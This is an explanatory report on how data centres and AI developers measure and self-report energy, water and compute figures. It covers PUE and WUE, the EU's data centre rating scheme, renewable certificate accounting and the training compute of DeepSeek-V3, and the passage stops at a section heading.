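# Self-Reported Compute and Energy Figures for AI Training: Metrics, Voluntary Codes, Audits and Reliability

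## What figures do data centres and AI developers report, and who relies on them?

Data centre operators and AI developers publish figures on the electricity, water and computing power they use, or file them with governments. Operators report mainly on buildings, giving annual electricity and water use and ratios that describe how efficiently a site runs. Developers report mainly on models, giving the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the hours for which chips ran, and occasionally an estimate of electricity use or carbon emissions. Almost all of these figures are self-reported, meaning that the company measured or estimated them itself, even if an auditor later reviewed them.

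A training run, the computing job that produces an AI model, has no electricity meter of its own. Much of the trouble with these figures comes from trying to work out its electricity use from the building's meter.

### Inside a data centre

A data centre is a building, or part of one, that houses servers together with the storage, network, power and cooling equipment that keeps them working. Definitions vary, however. In *Policies for Data Centre Energy Efficiency*, Harryvan (2023) compared those used by engineers, standards bodies and EU legislation, found that some could mean only the structure around the servers, and proposed wording that covers both the structure and the servers. Size thresholds also differ. One American engineering definition includes a room with a single cabinet drawing more than 2 kilowatts, while the EU's reporting duty starts at 500 kilowatts of installed computing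 equipment and a Texas survey in 2026 started at 25 megawatts. Two totals for "all data centres" can therefore cover quite different sets of buildings.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Energy demand from AI* that servers use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre, storage around 5% and network equipment up to 5%. Cooling uses from about 7% in an efficient site run by one of the largest cloud companies to over 30% in a less efficient site that a firm runs for itself. Batteries, backup generators, lighting and offices make up most of the rest. The IT load is the power that servers, storage and network equipment draw, and power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the site's total power to its IT load.

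News reports often confuse power with energy. Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity, measured in megawatts (MW) or, for very large totals, gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Energy is the total electricity used over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A site that draws a steady 100 MW uses 100 MWh every hour and 876,000 MWh in a year. Texas's grid operator estimates that 1 MW supplies about 250 Texas homes on a very hot day or a very cold night.

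The distinction between capacity and electricity use matters when comparing published figures. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reported that the IEA put the world's data centre capacity at about 120 GW in November 2026. Running at full power all year, that much capacity would use about 1,050 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million megawatt-hours each). In April 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimated that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, less than half that amount and 17% more than in 2024. Some of the gap arises because capacity grew between the two dates, but the main reason is that data halls fill up slowly and servers do not run at full power all the time.

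Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, about 1.7% of the world total of 28,600 TWh given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The IEA estimated the 485 TWh using a model, not meter readings. The model's key input is industry projections of server shipments, and the IEA acknowledges substantial uncertainty about both present and future consumption. Its November 2026 outlook projects that data centre consumption will reach about 1,000 TWh by 2030.

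### The training run

In a training run, thousands of AI chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), process a very large body of data for weeks or months and adjust the model's internal numbers as they go. Developers describe the size of a run by its training compute or its GPU-hours. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication). A GPU-hour is one chip reserved or running for one hour. Converting either figure into megawatt-hours of energy requires more information about the chips and the data centre.

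In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model on 10,000 rented chips for 60 days (14.4 million GPU-hours) in a building that holds 40,000 chips. The building's meter records the electricity for all 40,000 chips, for cooling and for everything else that runs there, including inference, the everyday use of finished models. To find how much electricity the training run used, someone has to separate the developer's chips from the rest and decide what share of the cooling to assign to them. If the developer moves half of the job to a second site, there are two meters, two cooling systems and perhaps two regional grids, and the run's emissions depend on how the developer split the work.

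Training and inference can also take place in different locations. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for companies that want to count the emissions of the AI they buy, therefore recommends that model providers report training emissions on a separate line.

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) reports that researchers can rarely retrieve live power readings months or years after a run has finished. They then have to work out the electricity use from the number of chips and hours.

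### From the meter to the public

A figure passes through several hands between the meter and the reader, and at each step some of the detail drops out.

| Who | Figures they normally have | Figures they normally lack |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, from the site's main meter | Electricity delivered, and when demand peaked | What the electricity did inside |
| Data centre operator | Site total, IT load, cooling, water | The work done on machines that tenants control |
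| Cloud customer | A bill in chip-hours, tokens or money | Meter readings |
| AI developer | Chips, hours and FLOP for each run; power readings if it owns the machines | The building's overhead, if it rents |
| Regulator | Whatever companies must file or agree to file | The records behind the filing, unless it can demand them |
| Public | Whatever companies or regulators release | Most detail on single sites and single runs |

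How much the operator can see depends on who owns the servers. Harryvan sorts data centres by who is responsible for the energy use. In an enterprise data centre, one owner controls the building, the machines and the software. In co-hosting, which covers most cloud services, a provider controls the building and the machines while customers control the software. In colocation, one company runs the building, and its customers own and run the servers inside it. A colocation operator can read its own meters accurately without knowing whether a tenant is training a model or serving web pages. Harryvan found that operators generally collect energy data for their own use, but little of it is public. Data on how much useful work the machines do is even scarcer, because operators mostly do not collect it.

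Cloud customers pay for the electricity they use but receive no figure for it. Cloud companies typically bill training customers by the number of chips and the hours of use. Businesses that buy access to a finished model are billed in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), messages, seats or money, and *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026) bases its whole method on these bills because nothing better is available. The large cloud companies do offer emissions tools, but these give customers the provider's own calculation. *Transparent Screening for LLM Inference and Training Impacts* (2026) lists the tools from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the French firm OVHcloud.

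Regulators can hold a lot of information that the public never sees, and Texas is a clear recent example. In August 2026 the state's governor ordered an audit of data centre projects, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, sent over 250 questions to more than 400 projects. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) reports that the questions covered power, water sources, cooling, ownership and financial assistance, and ended with an attestation that the answers were accurate. About 95% of the projects replied. ERCOT then asked for permission to publish the individual answers, and by 3 December six projects had indicated that they were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). An ERCOT executive attributed part of the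 reluctance to a question about exact coordinates. ERCOT now asks for the county instead, which may persuade a few more projects to agree. The regulators will not name the projects that decline.

### Four kinds of figure

A measured figure is read from an instrument over a stated period, while an estimated figure is calculated from other data and depends on the assumptions used. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.79 million GPU-hours, but it gave no measured power. *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, therefore assumed that each chip drew half of its rated 700 watts and that the building added 10%, which gave about 1.07 gigawatt-hours. If the chips had drawn 80% of their rated power, the same calculation would give 1.72 gigawatt-hours. DeepSeek reported the GPU-hours and outsiders estimated the energy, but the two figures are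 often cited together as if they were equally reliable.

Estimates can also rest on much less information than GPU-hours. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of training emissions across many published models, uses hardware and running time where developers disclose them. Otherwise it uses the operation count, then the size of the model, and finally the average for comparable models. For single chatbot queries, *Information is Power* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites published estimates from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours and attributes the spread to differences in method.

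Planned capacity, given in megawatts, describes future sites and can't be converted into current electricity use. By late July 2026 large customers had asked to connect 474 GW to the Texas grid, more than five times the state's record demand, and roughly 90% of the requests came from data centres. Some developers will drop out, and others will ask for more than they need, since data centres often oversize their grid connections at first and then fill up with servers gradually, according to the IEA. Even for the 93 AI sites already under way that it tracks, the IEA infers a potential capacity of 17 GW as of September 2026, compared with about 50 GW once they are complete. For the places where plans most exceed what the grid can support, including Texas and Northern Virginia, it warns that "not all this prospective capacity will be built" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion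 In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026).

A company-wide total covers every site a firm counts as its own, and often its offices. Even an accurately metered total may reveal almost nothing about AI, because it combines model training with search, video, email and rented cloud computing. If a cloud company rents halls in somebody else's building (colocation), the landlord and the tenant may also both count the same electricity, or each may leave it for the other to report.

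### Free choice, signed code, legal duty

Some companies publish figures voluntarily, in a sustainability report or in the paper that accompanies a new model. They choose the metric and the year, and they can stop publishing. Governments have also asked for data on a voluntary basis, with mixed results. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, approached 50 facilities for a pilot data centre survey that it wrote up in 2021, and got 9 responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*. In March 2026 the agency began three more voluntary pilots covering 196 companies, each of which is to report on at least one site. Its administrator told senators in a letter that the pilots were a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey.

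A voluntary code is a set of commitments that a company chooses to sign. Europe has had codes for data centres since 2008 and one for general-purpose AI models since July 2025. Signatories of the AI code can use it to help show that they comply with the law. Signing a commitment does not always require a company to report anything. On 4 March 2026, seven technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a White House initiative, and promised to bring or buy the electricity generation their data centres need. The letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office asks the EIA to make annual reporting compulsory, partly because there is otherwise no good way to tell whether the companies are keeping the pledge.

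Where reporting is mandatory, the law usually sets what a company must report and when. EU data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment already have to file figures every year. Companies that must file figures do not always have to publish them. The public rating scheme that the European Commission proposed in September 2026 would not require operators to disclose their total power use, according to Engadget's *The EU will force data centers to disclose their energy*.

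The United States has been moving slowly in the same direction. A 2024 Senate bill would have created a voluntary reporting system for AI's environmental effects. Its 2026 successor in the House would require yearly reports from AI data centres above 50 MW, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Neither is law. On 27 November 2026 the EIA proposed an annual survey of every data centre with a computing capacity of 1 MW or more, about 1,400 in total. The proposal leaves open whether answering would be compulsory, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Mandatory reporting changes who answers, but respondents still take the measurements themselves, so even figures filed under the strictest of these rules would be self-reported.

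### Who uses the figures

Grid planners want to know a site's peak power draw, the hour it will occur, and how much of the requested connection capacity the site will ever use. An annual total helps them little, particularly for AI sites, where the IEA finds that server load can repeatedly swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second.

Climate accountants, who compile companies' emissions inventories, want to know how much of a cloud or AI supplier's emissions to count in a client's inventory. Revised European reporting standards call for companies to list purchased cloud and data centre services separately, where applicable.

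AI regulators are more interested in how many operations went into training a model than in how much energy it used, because the EU's AI Act uses the number of operations to help decide which models carry extra obligations.

Investors want to know how much of the announced capacity will actually draw power and earn money, and how soon.

Local communities want to know who owns the site, how much electricity and water it uses, and whether the cost will be added to their own utility bills. Eugene Vindman, a congressman from Virginia, introduced a bill in late October 2026 that covers similar questions. It would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports, according to Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power*.

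## How are a data centre's energy and water figures defined and measured?

Most published figures on a data centre's efficiency are ratios between a few annual readings. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out how operators in the EU should take those readings. Among other things, operators report the energy the whole site used, the energy its IT equipment used, the water it took in, the heat it passed to users outside, and the renewable energy it can claim. These quantities give four ratios, which the table calculates for a hypothetical site used throughout this section.

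| Ratio | Formula | Hypothetical site |
|---|---|---|
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | Total energy ÷ IT energy | 120 GWh ÷ 100 GWh = 1.20 |
| Water usage effectiveness (WUE) | Water taken in (m³) ÷ IT energy (MWh) | 50,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.50 |
| Energy reuse factor (ERF) | Heat reused outside the site ÷ total energy | 12 GWh ÷ 120 GWh = 0.10 |
| Renewable energy factor (REF) | Renewable energy ÷ total energy | 108 GWh ÷ 120 GWh = 0.90 |

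One cubic metre per megawatt-hour equals one litre per kilowatt-hour, so a WUE of 0.50 means half a litre of water for each kilowatt-hour that the IT equipment uses. ERF counts heat only when an outside user takes it over, and the operator must subtract any heat that helps to cool the data centre. It counts a kilowatt-hour of heat in lukewarm water the same as a kilowatt-hour of electricity, although electricity is far more useful. Operators report the temperature of the waste heat separately.

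For the detailed methods, the regulation refers to the European standards series EN 50600-4 "or equivalent". Part 4-2 covers PUE, 4-3 covers REF, 4-6 covers ERF and 4-9 covers WUE. Parts 2, 3, 6 and 9 of the international series ISO/IEC 30134 cover the same four ratios. These ISO/IEC parts were first published in 2016 for PUE and REF, 2021 for ERF and 2022 for WUE.

### The EU label

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission published a second act, the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which turns PUE and WUE into public grades from A to G. The grade boundaries come from the Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft dated March.

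| Grade | PUE | WUE (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.15 or less | 0.1 or less |
| B | over 1.15, up to 1.25 | over 0.1, up to 0.2 |
| C | over 1.25, up to 1.35 | over 0.2, up to 0.4 |
| D | over 1.35, up to 1.5 | over 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| E | over 1.5, up to 1.7 | over 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| F | over 1.7, up to 1.9 | over 0.8, up to 1.0 |
| G | over 1.9 | over 1.0 |

A revised draft in July kept both scales, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). The September text has the same limits for A and G (National Law Review, 2026). The hypothetical site would get a B for energy and a D for water.

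The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object to the act, and can extend that period by two more, but they cannot amend it. If it passes, the EU database will generate the first labels by 15 August 2027 from data that operators file each May for the previous calendar year. Each label is valid until the following 15 August. If a member state has not confirmed by then that its operators' filings are complete, the old label can stay in force until 31 December at the latest, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026). According to Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026), operators cannot challenge a grade once the database has issued it, so they must correct any errors before filing. The Commission must review the scheme by the end of 2028.

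The Commission has left a site's total electricity use off the label, as DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, had argued it should. The association said that total consumption mostly reflects a site's size, and that competitors could use it to work out the site's computing capacity and customer base. Total consumption does not measure efficiency, but without it on the label, two sites with a PUE of 1.20 get the same B even if one uses a hundred times as much electricity as the other.

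### Where the meter sits

Operators measure total energy where power enters the site, before the switchgear that selects between the grid and the backup supply. The total also includes fuel the site burns for cooling and electricity from its backup generators.

IT energy is harder to define because electricity passes through several devices before it reaches a server, and some of it turns into heat along the way. The first is an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which provides battery power until the generators start. The electricity then goes through distribution units in the hall to the server racks. Under the 2024 regulation, operators measure IT energy at the UPS. A site without a UPS can measure at the distribution unit or at another point it specifies. Operators must keep records of their measuring points and devices for at least ten years.

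Suppose the hypothetical site's meters show 100 GWh at the UPS but only 97 GWh at the servers, because the cables and distribution units between them lose 3 GWh. The PUE is 120 ÷ 100, or 1.20, with the UPS reading and 120 ÷ 97, or 1.24, with the server reading. The difference arises because the 3 GWh counts as IT energy in the first calculation and as overhead in the second.

The September act moves the measurement closer to the IT equipment, and the July draft placed it at the rack. Moving the meter further along the line can raise a site's PUE but not lower it, because the meter records the same IT energy or less, and a smaller denominator raises the ratio. Linklaters, however, expected the finer measurement to improve PUE values. The hypothetical site would stay in grade B at 1.24, but a site with a PUE of 1.23 at the UPS and the same losses would move to 1.27 and drop to a C. Comparisons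 of PUE figures from before and after the change need to allow for this, since some sites will appear to get worse only because the meter moved.

A site's total energy figure also depends on what is counted. Waste heat from a data centre is often too cool for a district heating network, so some sites use heat pumps to raise its temperature. The March and July drafts let operators subtract the heat pumps' electricity from the site's total. If heat pumps accounted for 4 GWh of the hypothetical site's 120 GWh, its PUE would fall from 1.20 to 1.16. The subtraction rewards heat reuse, but the site still draws the 4 GWh from the grid.

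### When PUE moves the wrong way

Because PUE divides by IT energy, saving electricity inside the servers can make the ratio worse. Most servers contain fans that draw power through the server, so their consumption counts as IT energy. If the hypothetical site replaced these fans with liquid cooling, its IT energy might fall from 100 to 95 GWh while the new pumps raised the overhead from 20 to 22 GWh. The site would then use 117 GWh instead of 120, but its PUE would rise from 1.20 to 1.23.

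PUE can also improve while a site's total energy use rises. If an operator lets the halls run warmer, the cooling plant uses less energy, but the server fans may spin faster. If overhead fell from 20 to 17 GWh and the fans raised IT energy from 100 to 104 GWh, the site's total would rise from 120 to 121 GWh, while its PUE would improve from 1.20 to 1.16.

Part load has a larger effect, because some cooling and power equipment draws much the same power however busy the servers are. For example, a site might have a constant overhead of 8 MW plus 0.12 MW for every megawatt of IT load. At an IT load of 100 MW it draws 120 MW, and its PUE is 1.20. At 25 MW, perhaps because tenants have not yet filled the halls, it draws 36 MW and its PUE is 1.44, which would lower its grade from B to D with the same equipment. If the full site's operator switched off idle servers drawing 20 MW, the site's draw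 would fall from 120 MW to 97.6 MW, but its PUE would worsen slightly to 1.22. DIGITALEUROPE supports PUE as a mandatory indicator but concedes that it can hide the inefficient use of IT equipment.

An operator can keep the part-load problem out of its reported figure by quoting the PUE that engineers calculated for the finished building, usually at a high load. This design value is legitimate if clearly labelled, but it describes a plan. Under the EU scheme, according to InfoCom, sites that have not opened may file the results they expect after two full calendar years of operation, and must file actual data from their first year of operation. An earlier proposal, set out in a 2025 technical study for the Commission, would have printed the design PUE next to the operating PUE, according to the Uptime Institute, a data centre advisory firm, so that readers could see the gap for each site.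 Proposals for minimum standards already allow for such a gap. IO+'s *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (2026) reports possible limits for new sites of 1.3 by design and 1.4 within three years of operation.

Operators complain most about the effect of climate. The same servers need more cooling in Seville than in Helsinki, so an equally well-run site in Seville will tend to have a higher PUE. The EU measures local heat in cooling degree days, which add up how far daily average temperatures rise above 21°C on hot days over a year. The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, an industry group whose signatories commit to efficiency targets, asked the Commission in its *Comments on the Draft EU Data Centre Sustainability Rating Scheme* (2026) to define a few climate zones and set different grade limits for each. The label would still show the measured PUE.

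The Commission kept a single scale. It puts the cooling degree days on the label and will attach a common document explaining how climate affects PUE. The stated aim is to let people compare sites in the same region or with similar characteristics. A single scale does little harm for that purpose. *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026) presents the argument of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, another technology trade group, that grades should not use the same criteria for Finland and southern Spain.

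Which side is right depends on what a grade is for. A buyer who wants to know how well a company runs its sites should prefer a grade adjusted for climate. A grid operator in southern Spain needs the unadjusted figure, because it has to supply the extra power that cooling takes in a hot climate. The dispute will matter more if the Commission bases minimum standards on the same scale, because an unadjusted limit would be harder to meet in the south. The Commission's consultation on such standards closes on 14 December 2026, and National Law Review expects a legislative proposal in the second quarter of 2027.

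### The missing measure of work

A PUE of 1.20 means that a site uses 20% more energy than its IT equipment alone. It doesn't measure how much work that equipment does. A hall of ten-year-old servers that sit idle most of the day can have an excellent PUE, as good as or better than that of a hall of new servers that does many times the work for the same electricity.

Some engineers, mainly those who run supercomputers, have tried to fix the fan problem by moving the boundary inside the server. Their ratio, total-power usage effectiveness (TUE), divides the site's total energy by the energy that reaches the processors, memory and other computing parts. If these parts use 90 GWh both before and after the switch to liquid cooling, the hypothetical site's TUE improves from 1.33 to 1.30, in line with the fall in total electricity use. TUE requires measurements inside each server, which a colocation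 landlord cannot take on its tenants' machines, and it still does not measure how much useful work the computing parts do.

To capture computing capacity, the 2024 regulation requires operators to report the summed performance ratings of their servers, based on a benchmark called SERT that manufacturers run on each server model, and the total capacity of their storage devices. Both figures describe what the equipment could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Operators must include at least the equipment they installed after the regulation took effect, so the totals can omit older machines. If an operator has no rating for a configuration, it can estimate one, for instance from a table of processor part numbers. That works reasonably well for ordinary servers, but in an AI server the GPUs do most of the arithmetic, so a rating based mainly on the central processor misses most of the machine's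 capacity.

Two parts of the ISO/IEC series also deal with servers. Part 4 compares the servers' maximum performance with their maximum power, and part 5 averages how busy their processors are. A program stuck in a loop could produce a high reading on part 5.

Operators also had to report data traffic, meaning the site's incoming and outgoing bandwidth and the volume of data that passed through it. Traffic is a poor guide to how much computing a site does, because a video service sends out huge amounts of data with modest computation, while a training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks and send out little more than a finished model. The 2026 act removes the traffic indicators.

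It does not replace them on the label. In April, the Uptime Institute objected in *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) that the draft did not address the efficiency of IT equipment. DIGITALEUROPE wanted no new IT measure on the label before 2030, when it expects standards to be ready. The Commission has left the question to its 2028 review. The delay is defensible, since a bad measure of work could mislead buyers more than no measure. Meanwhile, an operator that replaces wasteful servers gets no credit in its energy grade and may even score slightly worse, as the example of the idle servers shows.

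### Water

WUE covers water that crosses the site's boundary, but not the water that power stations evaporate to generate its electricity. A data centre that cools with air alone can therefore have a WUE close to zero, even though generating the extra electricity it needs uses water elsewhere.

The 2024 formula counts all the water a site takes in, including seawater. The March 2026 draft counts only freshwater, and the September text does the same, according to ZeroUno's *Consumi data center*. This narrows the count for WUE. If 30,000 of the hypothetical site's 50,000 cubic metres came from the sea, its WUE would fall from 0.50 to 0.20 and its grade would rise from D to B. Linklaters and National Law Review both suggest that the change could broaden what operators have to count, because a separate indicator for drinking water now covers all freshwater, including rivers and groundwater. That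 indicator does cover more than before, but the old WUE formula never used it.

The March draft also got the units wrong, dividing cubic metres by kilowatt-hours where the 2024 regulation uses megawatt-hours. Taken literally, the formula would make every WUE a thousand times smaller and give almost every data centre in Europe an A. The grade limits only make sense in litres per kilowatt-hour, the unit Linklaters gives for the July draft.

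A more serious difficulty is that water and energy trade off. Evaporative cooling removes heat by letting water evaporate, which saves electricity but uses a lot of water. Suppose the hypothetical site could use either evaporative cooling, with a PUE of 1.15 and a WUE of 1.1, or dry cooling, with a PUE of 1.30 and a WUE of 0.05. Evaporative cooling would get an A for energy and a G for water, while dry cooling would get a C for energy and an A for water. Dry cooling would save 105,000 cubic metres of water a year but use an extra 15 GWh of electricity. That may be worthwhile in a region short of water, but it probably isn't next to a large river.

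Peters objects that the water grade could push operators towards cooling that uses more energy and causes more emissions. The Commission's explanatory document will describe the trade-off, and operators will state how their water use relates to water stress in their area, but neither changes the grade. The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact considers the water bands too narrow for Europe's range of climates and cooling systems, but the Commission left them as they were.

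### Renewable energy on paper

REF differs from the other ratios because much of the renewable energy in it comes from contracts and certificates. Nobody can trace grid electricity from a particular wind farm to a particular server, so the 2024 regulation lets an operator count three kinds of renewable energy: power it generates on site, for example with solar panels; power it buys through a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract with a particular generator; and power covered by guarantees of origin, tradable certificates that each represent one megawatt-hour from a renewable source and that the operator can buy without buying the electricity itself.

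The certificates also prevent double counting. A generator receives them for the renewable power it produces, and whoever cancels a certificate can claim the megawatt-hour it represents. An operator with solar panels or a power contract must hold and cancel the associated certificates, and if it sells any, it must subtract that energy from its claim.

Suppose the hypothetical site's solar panels produced 4 GWh. It also bought 60 GWh from a wind farm under a long-term contract but sold the certificates for 10 GWh of it, and it bought separate certificates for another 54 GWh. The site can claim 4 + 50 + 54 = 108 GWh, which gives it an REF of 0.90. The separate certificates could come from a decades-old hydroelectric dam in another country, and they could represent power generated in May while the site used coal power in January. Finnish Energy, an industry association, accepts this, saying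 that the certificates follow a "book-and-claim" model that does not depend on proof of physical delivery.

A site's electricity use can produce two different emissions totals. Location-based emissions multiply the electricity a site buys by the average emissions of the local grid. Market-based emissions use the contracts and certificates the company holds, and apply a separate factor to the remainder. The hypothetical site buys 116 GWh from the grid, since its panels supply the other 4 GWh. If the grid averages 300 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the site's location-based emissions are 34,800 tonnes. Its contracts and certificates cover all but 12 GWh. If electricity that nobody has claimed as renewable averages 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, its market-based emissions are 6,000 tonnes. Both totals can be correct, but the location-based figure is closer to the effect of the site's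 demand on the local grid, while the market-based figure reflects what the company bought. A company that cites only the market-based figure can report falling emissions while its electricity use grows.

The 2025 proposal for the EU label would have shown both totals. No emissions figure appears in the March draft's list of label contents or in accounts of the September label. Readers get a breakdown of energy sources instead.

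### Time, place and age

In its March draft, the Commission tried to tie certificates more closely to the power a site uses. A certificate would have counted only if the electricity was generated in the same 15-minute period as the site's consumption, in the same bidding zone (an area with a single wholesale electricity price), and by a generator no more than ten years old. The time and place conditions would have applied only where the member state issued certificates that precise. Long-term certificate contracts in place by 15 May 2026 would have been exempt from the age rule until they ended or came up for renewal.

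Matching by time would have made a large difference. For example, a site that draws a steady 10 MW uses 240 MWh a day. If it buys certificates from a solar farm that produces 30 MW for eight hours, also 240 MWh, the certificates cover all of its electricity over the whole day. If they are matched in 15-minute periods, they can cover no more than the site uses in each period, so only 10 MW counts for eight hours, which is 80 MWh, or a third of the total.

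These conditions did not apply to power purchase agreements. Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026) suggests one reason is that such contracts usually pay for new wind or solar plants.

The power industry and data centre operators both opposed the draft. Eurelectric's *Delegated Regulation on a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) argues that older plants produce electricity with the same climate benefit as new ones, and that the rules would treat data centres differently from every other industry. Eurelectric represents companies that supply certificates, including certificates from old plants. Its first point is correct but doesn't address the reason for the age limit. A dam from the 1970s would run whether or not a data centre bought its certificates, so the purchase probably adds no clean power, while steady demand for certificates from new plants might help get more of them built.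 Finnish Energy objects to the place rule because bidding zones differ widely in size and often follow policy choices. Sweden has four zones, while Germany and Luxembourg share one, so a "same zone" rule would be much stricter in Sweden.

The Commission then split the figure in two. In the July draft, an ordinary certificate counts if it comes from a bidding zone connected to the site's own, and it doesn't have to match the time of consumption. The strict conditions return for a separate indicator, which shows how much of a site's energy comes from new capacity. According to ZeroUno's description of the September text, contracts count towards new capacity only if the plant entered service or was substantially renovated no more than ten years earlier. Certificates must also match the period of consumption, using the shortest time interval available in the member state, and come from the same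 bidding zone or country.

| | Ordinary certificates, March draft | Ordinary certificates, July draft | "New capacity" certificates, September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Same 15 minutes, if available | No matching | Shortest interval available |
| Place | Same bidding zone, if available | Connected bidding zone | Same zone or country |
| Age of plant | Up to 10 years | No limit | Up to 10 years |

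This comes close to what the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact had asked for, a simple REF with energy sourcing details shown separately. It also still allows a site to report an REF of 1.0 on annual certificates alone. In the first EU reporting round, over 70% of sites claimed that renewables covered their whole year's use, so the ordinary REF does little to distinguish them. The new-capacity share should be more informative.

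IO+ criticises the scheme for letting data centres that run on fossil fuels earn high ratings by buying annual certificates. This criticism applies more to the chart of energy sources than to the grades, which are based on PUE and WUE. Neither metric takes account of where electricity comes from, so a site that runs on coal could get an A for energy without buying any certificates. The certificate loophole would matter more under minimum standards, which, IO+ reports, may require an REF of 100% by 2030.

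The September act also brings in nuclear power, through a low-emission energy factor (LEEF). Mondaq's *Regulation establishing common rating scheme for data centres* (2026) lists the new inputs as nuclear energy from certificates, power contracts and on-site plants, and total low-emission energy. LEEF is presumably low-emission energy divided by the site's total energy, as REF is for renewables. A site that covers 70 of its 120 GWh with renewables and the other 50 with nuclear power would then have an REF of 0.58 and a LEEF of 1.00.

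Peters complains that LEEF falls outside international standards and leaves out geothermal energy, clean hydrogen and battery discharge. The geothermal and battery objections are hard to follow. EU law already classes geothermal energy as renewable, and a battery only returns electricity that another source generated, so counting its output could count the same energy twice. The hydrogen objection is more reasonable, because a site might burn hydrogen instead of diesel in its backup generators. The 2028 review may consider adding more low-emission sources.

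## How are the compute and energy of a training run worked out?

PUE and the other ratios describe a whole site over a year. A training run has no meter of its own, so its developer has to work out its compute and energy use from other records. Developers can calculate the number of arithmetic operations from either the model or the chips, and estimate electricity use from chip-hours. DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for outsiders to try all three calculations on the same run.

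### Counting from the model

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns from text split into tokens. For every token of training text, the chips run a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter so that the prediction improves. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs about twice as many operations, according to *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on methods for predicting how models improve with scale. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

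Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it uses a design known as mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few parts of the model. About 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, and only those count. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

With all 671 billion parameters, the formula would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, 18 times as much. This would move the model above 10²⁵, the threshold past which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula with the total number of parameters, but only for dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family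 of mixture-of-experts models, follows the Commission's method and uses active parameters.

### Counting from the chips

The other method needs no knowledge of the model:

Training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is a chip's average speed as a share of its peak speed. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from their own memory and from other chips. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with export rules. An H800 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training. At that speed, 2.788 million GPU-hours would amount to 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The two methods agree only if utilisation was about 33%.

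DeepSeek later published its own measurements in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), which reports that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day at a utilisation of either 38.9% or 43.7%, depending on how attention is counted. Attention is the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the same passage. During training a token may only draw on the tokens before it, so half of these comparisons are unnecessary. Only the higher percentage counts them.

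These measurements explain the gap between 33% and 39%. At 272.8 billion tokens a day, processing 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, which leaves about 120,000 of the reported hours for other stages. Over those 54 days, the measured speed gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the lower count and 4.1 × 10²⁴ by the higher, 12% and 26% more than the formula gives. Attention accounts for nearly all of the difference. The lower count is 250 billion operations per token and the higher is 280 billion, so half of the attention work must take about 30 billion operations. Subtracting that from the lower count leaves about 219 billion, almost the same as the formula's 6 × 37 billion = 222 billion.

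The formula is therefore accurate for what it covers, but it omits attention. Under the Commission's guidelines, this omission counts as negligible if the model has far more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens it handles at once. Any modern language model easily meets this condition, but the omission is clearly not negligible for DeepSeek-V3.

### Guessing the utilisation

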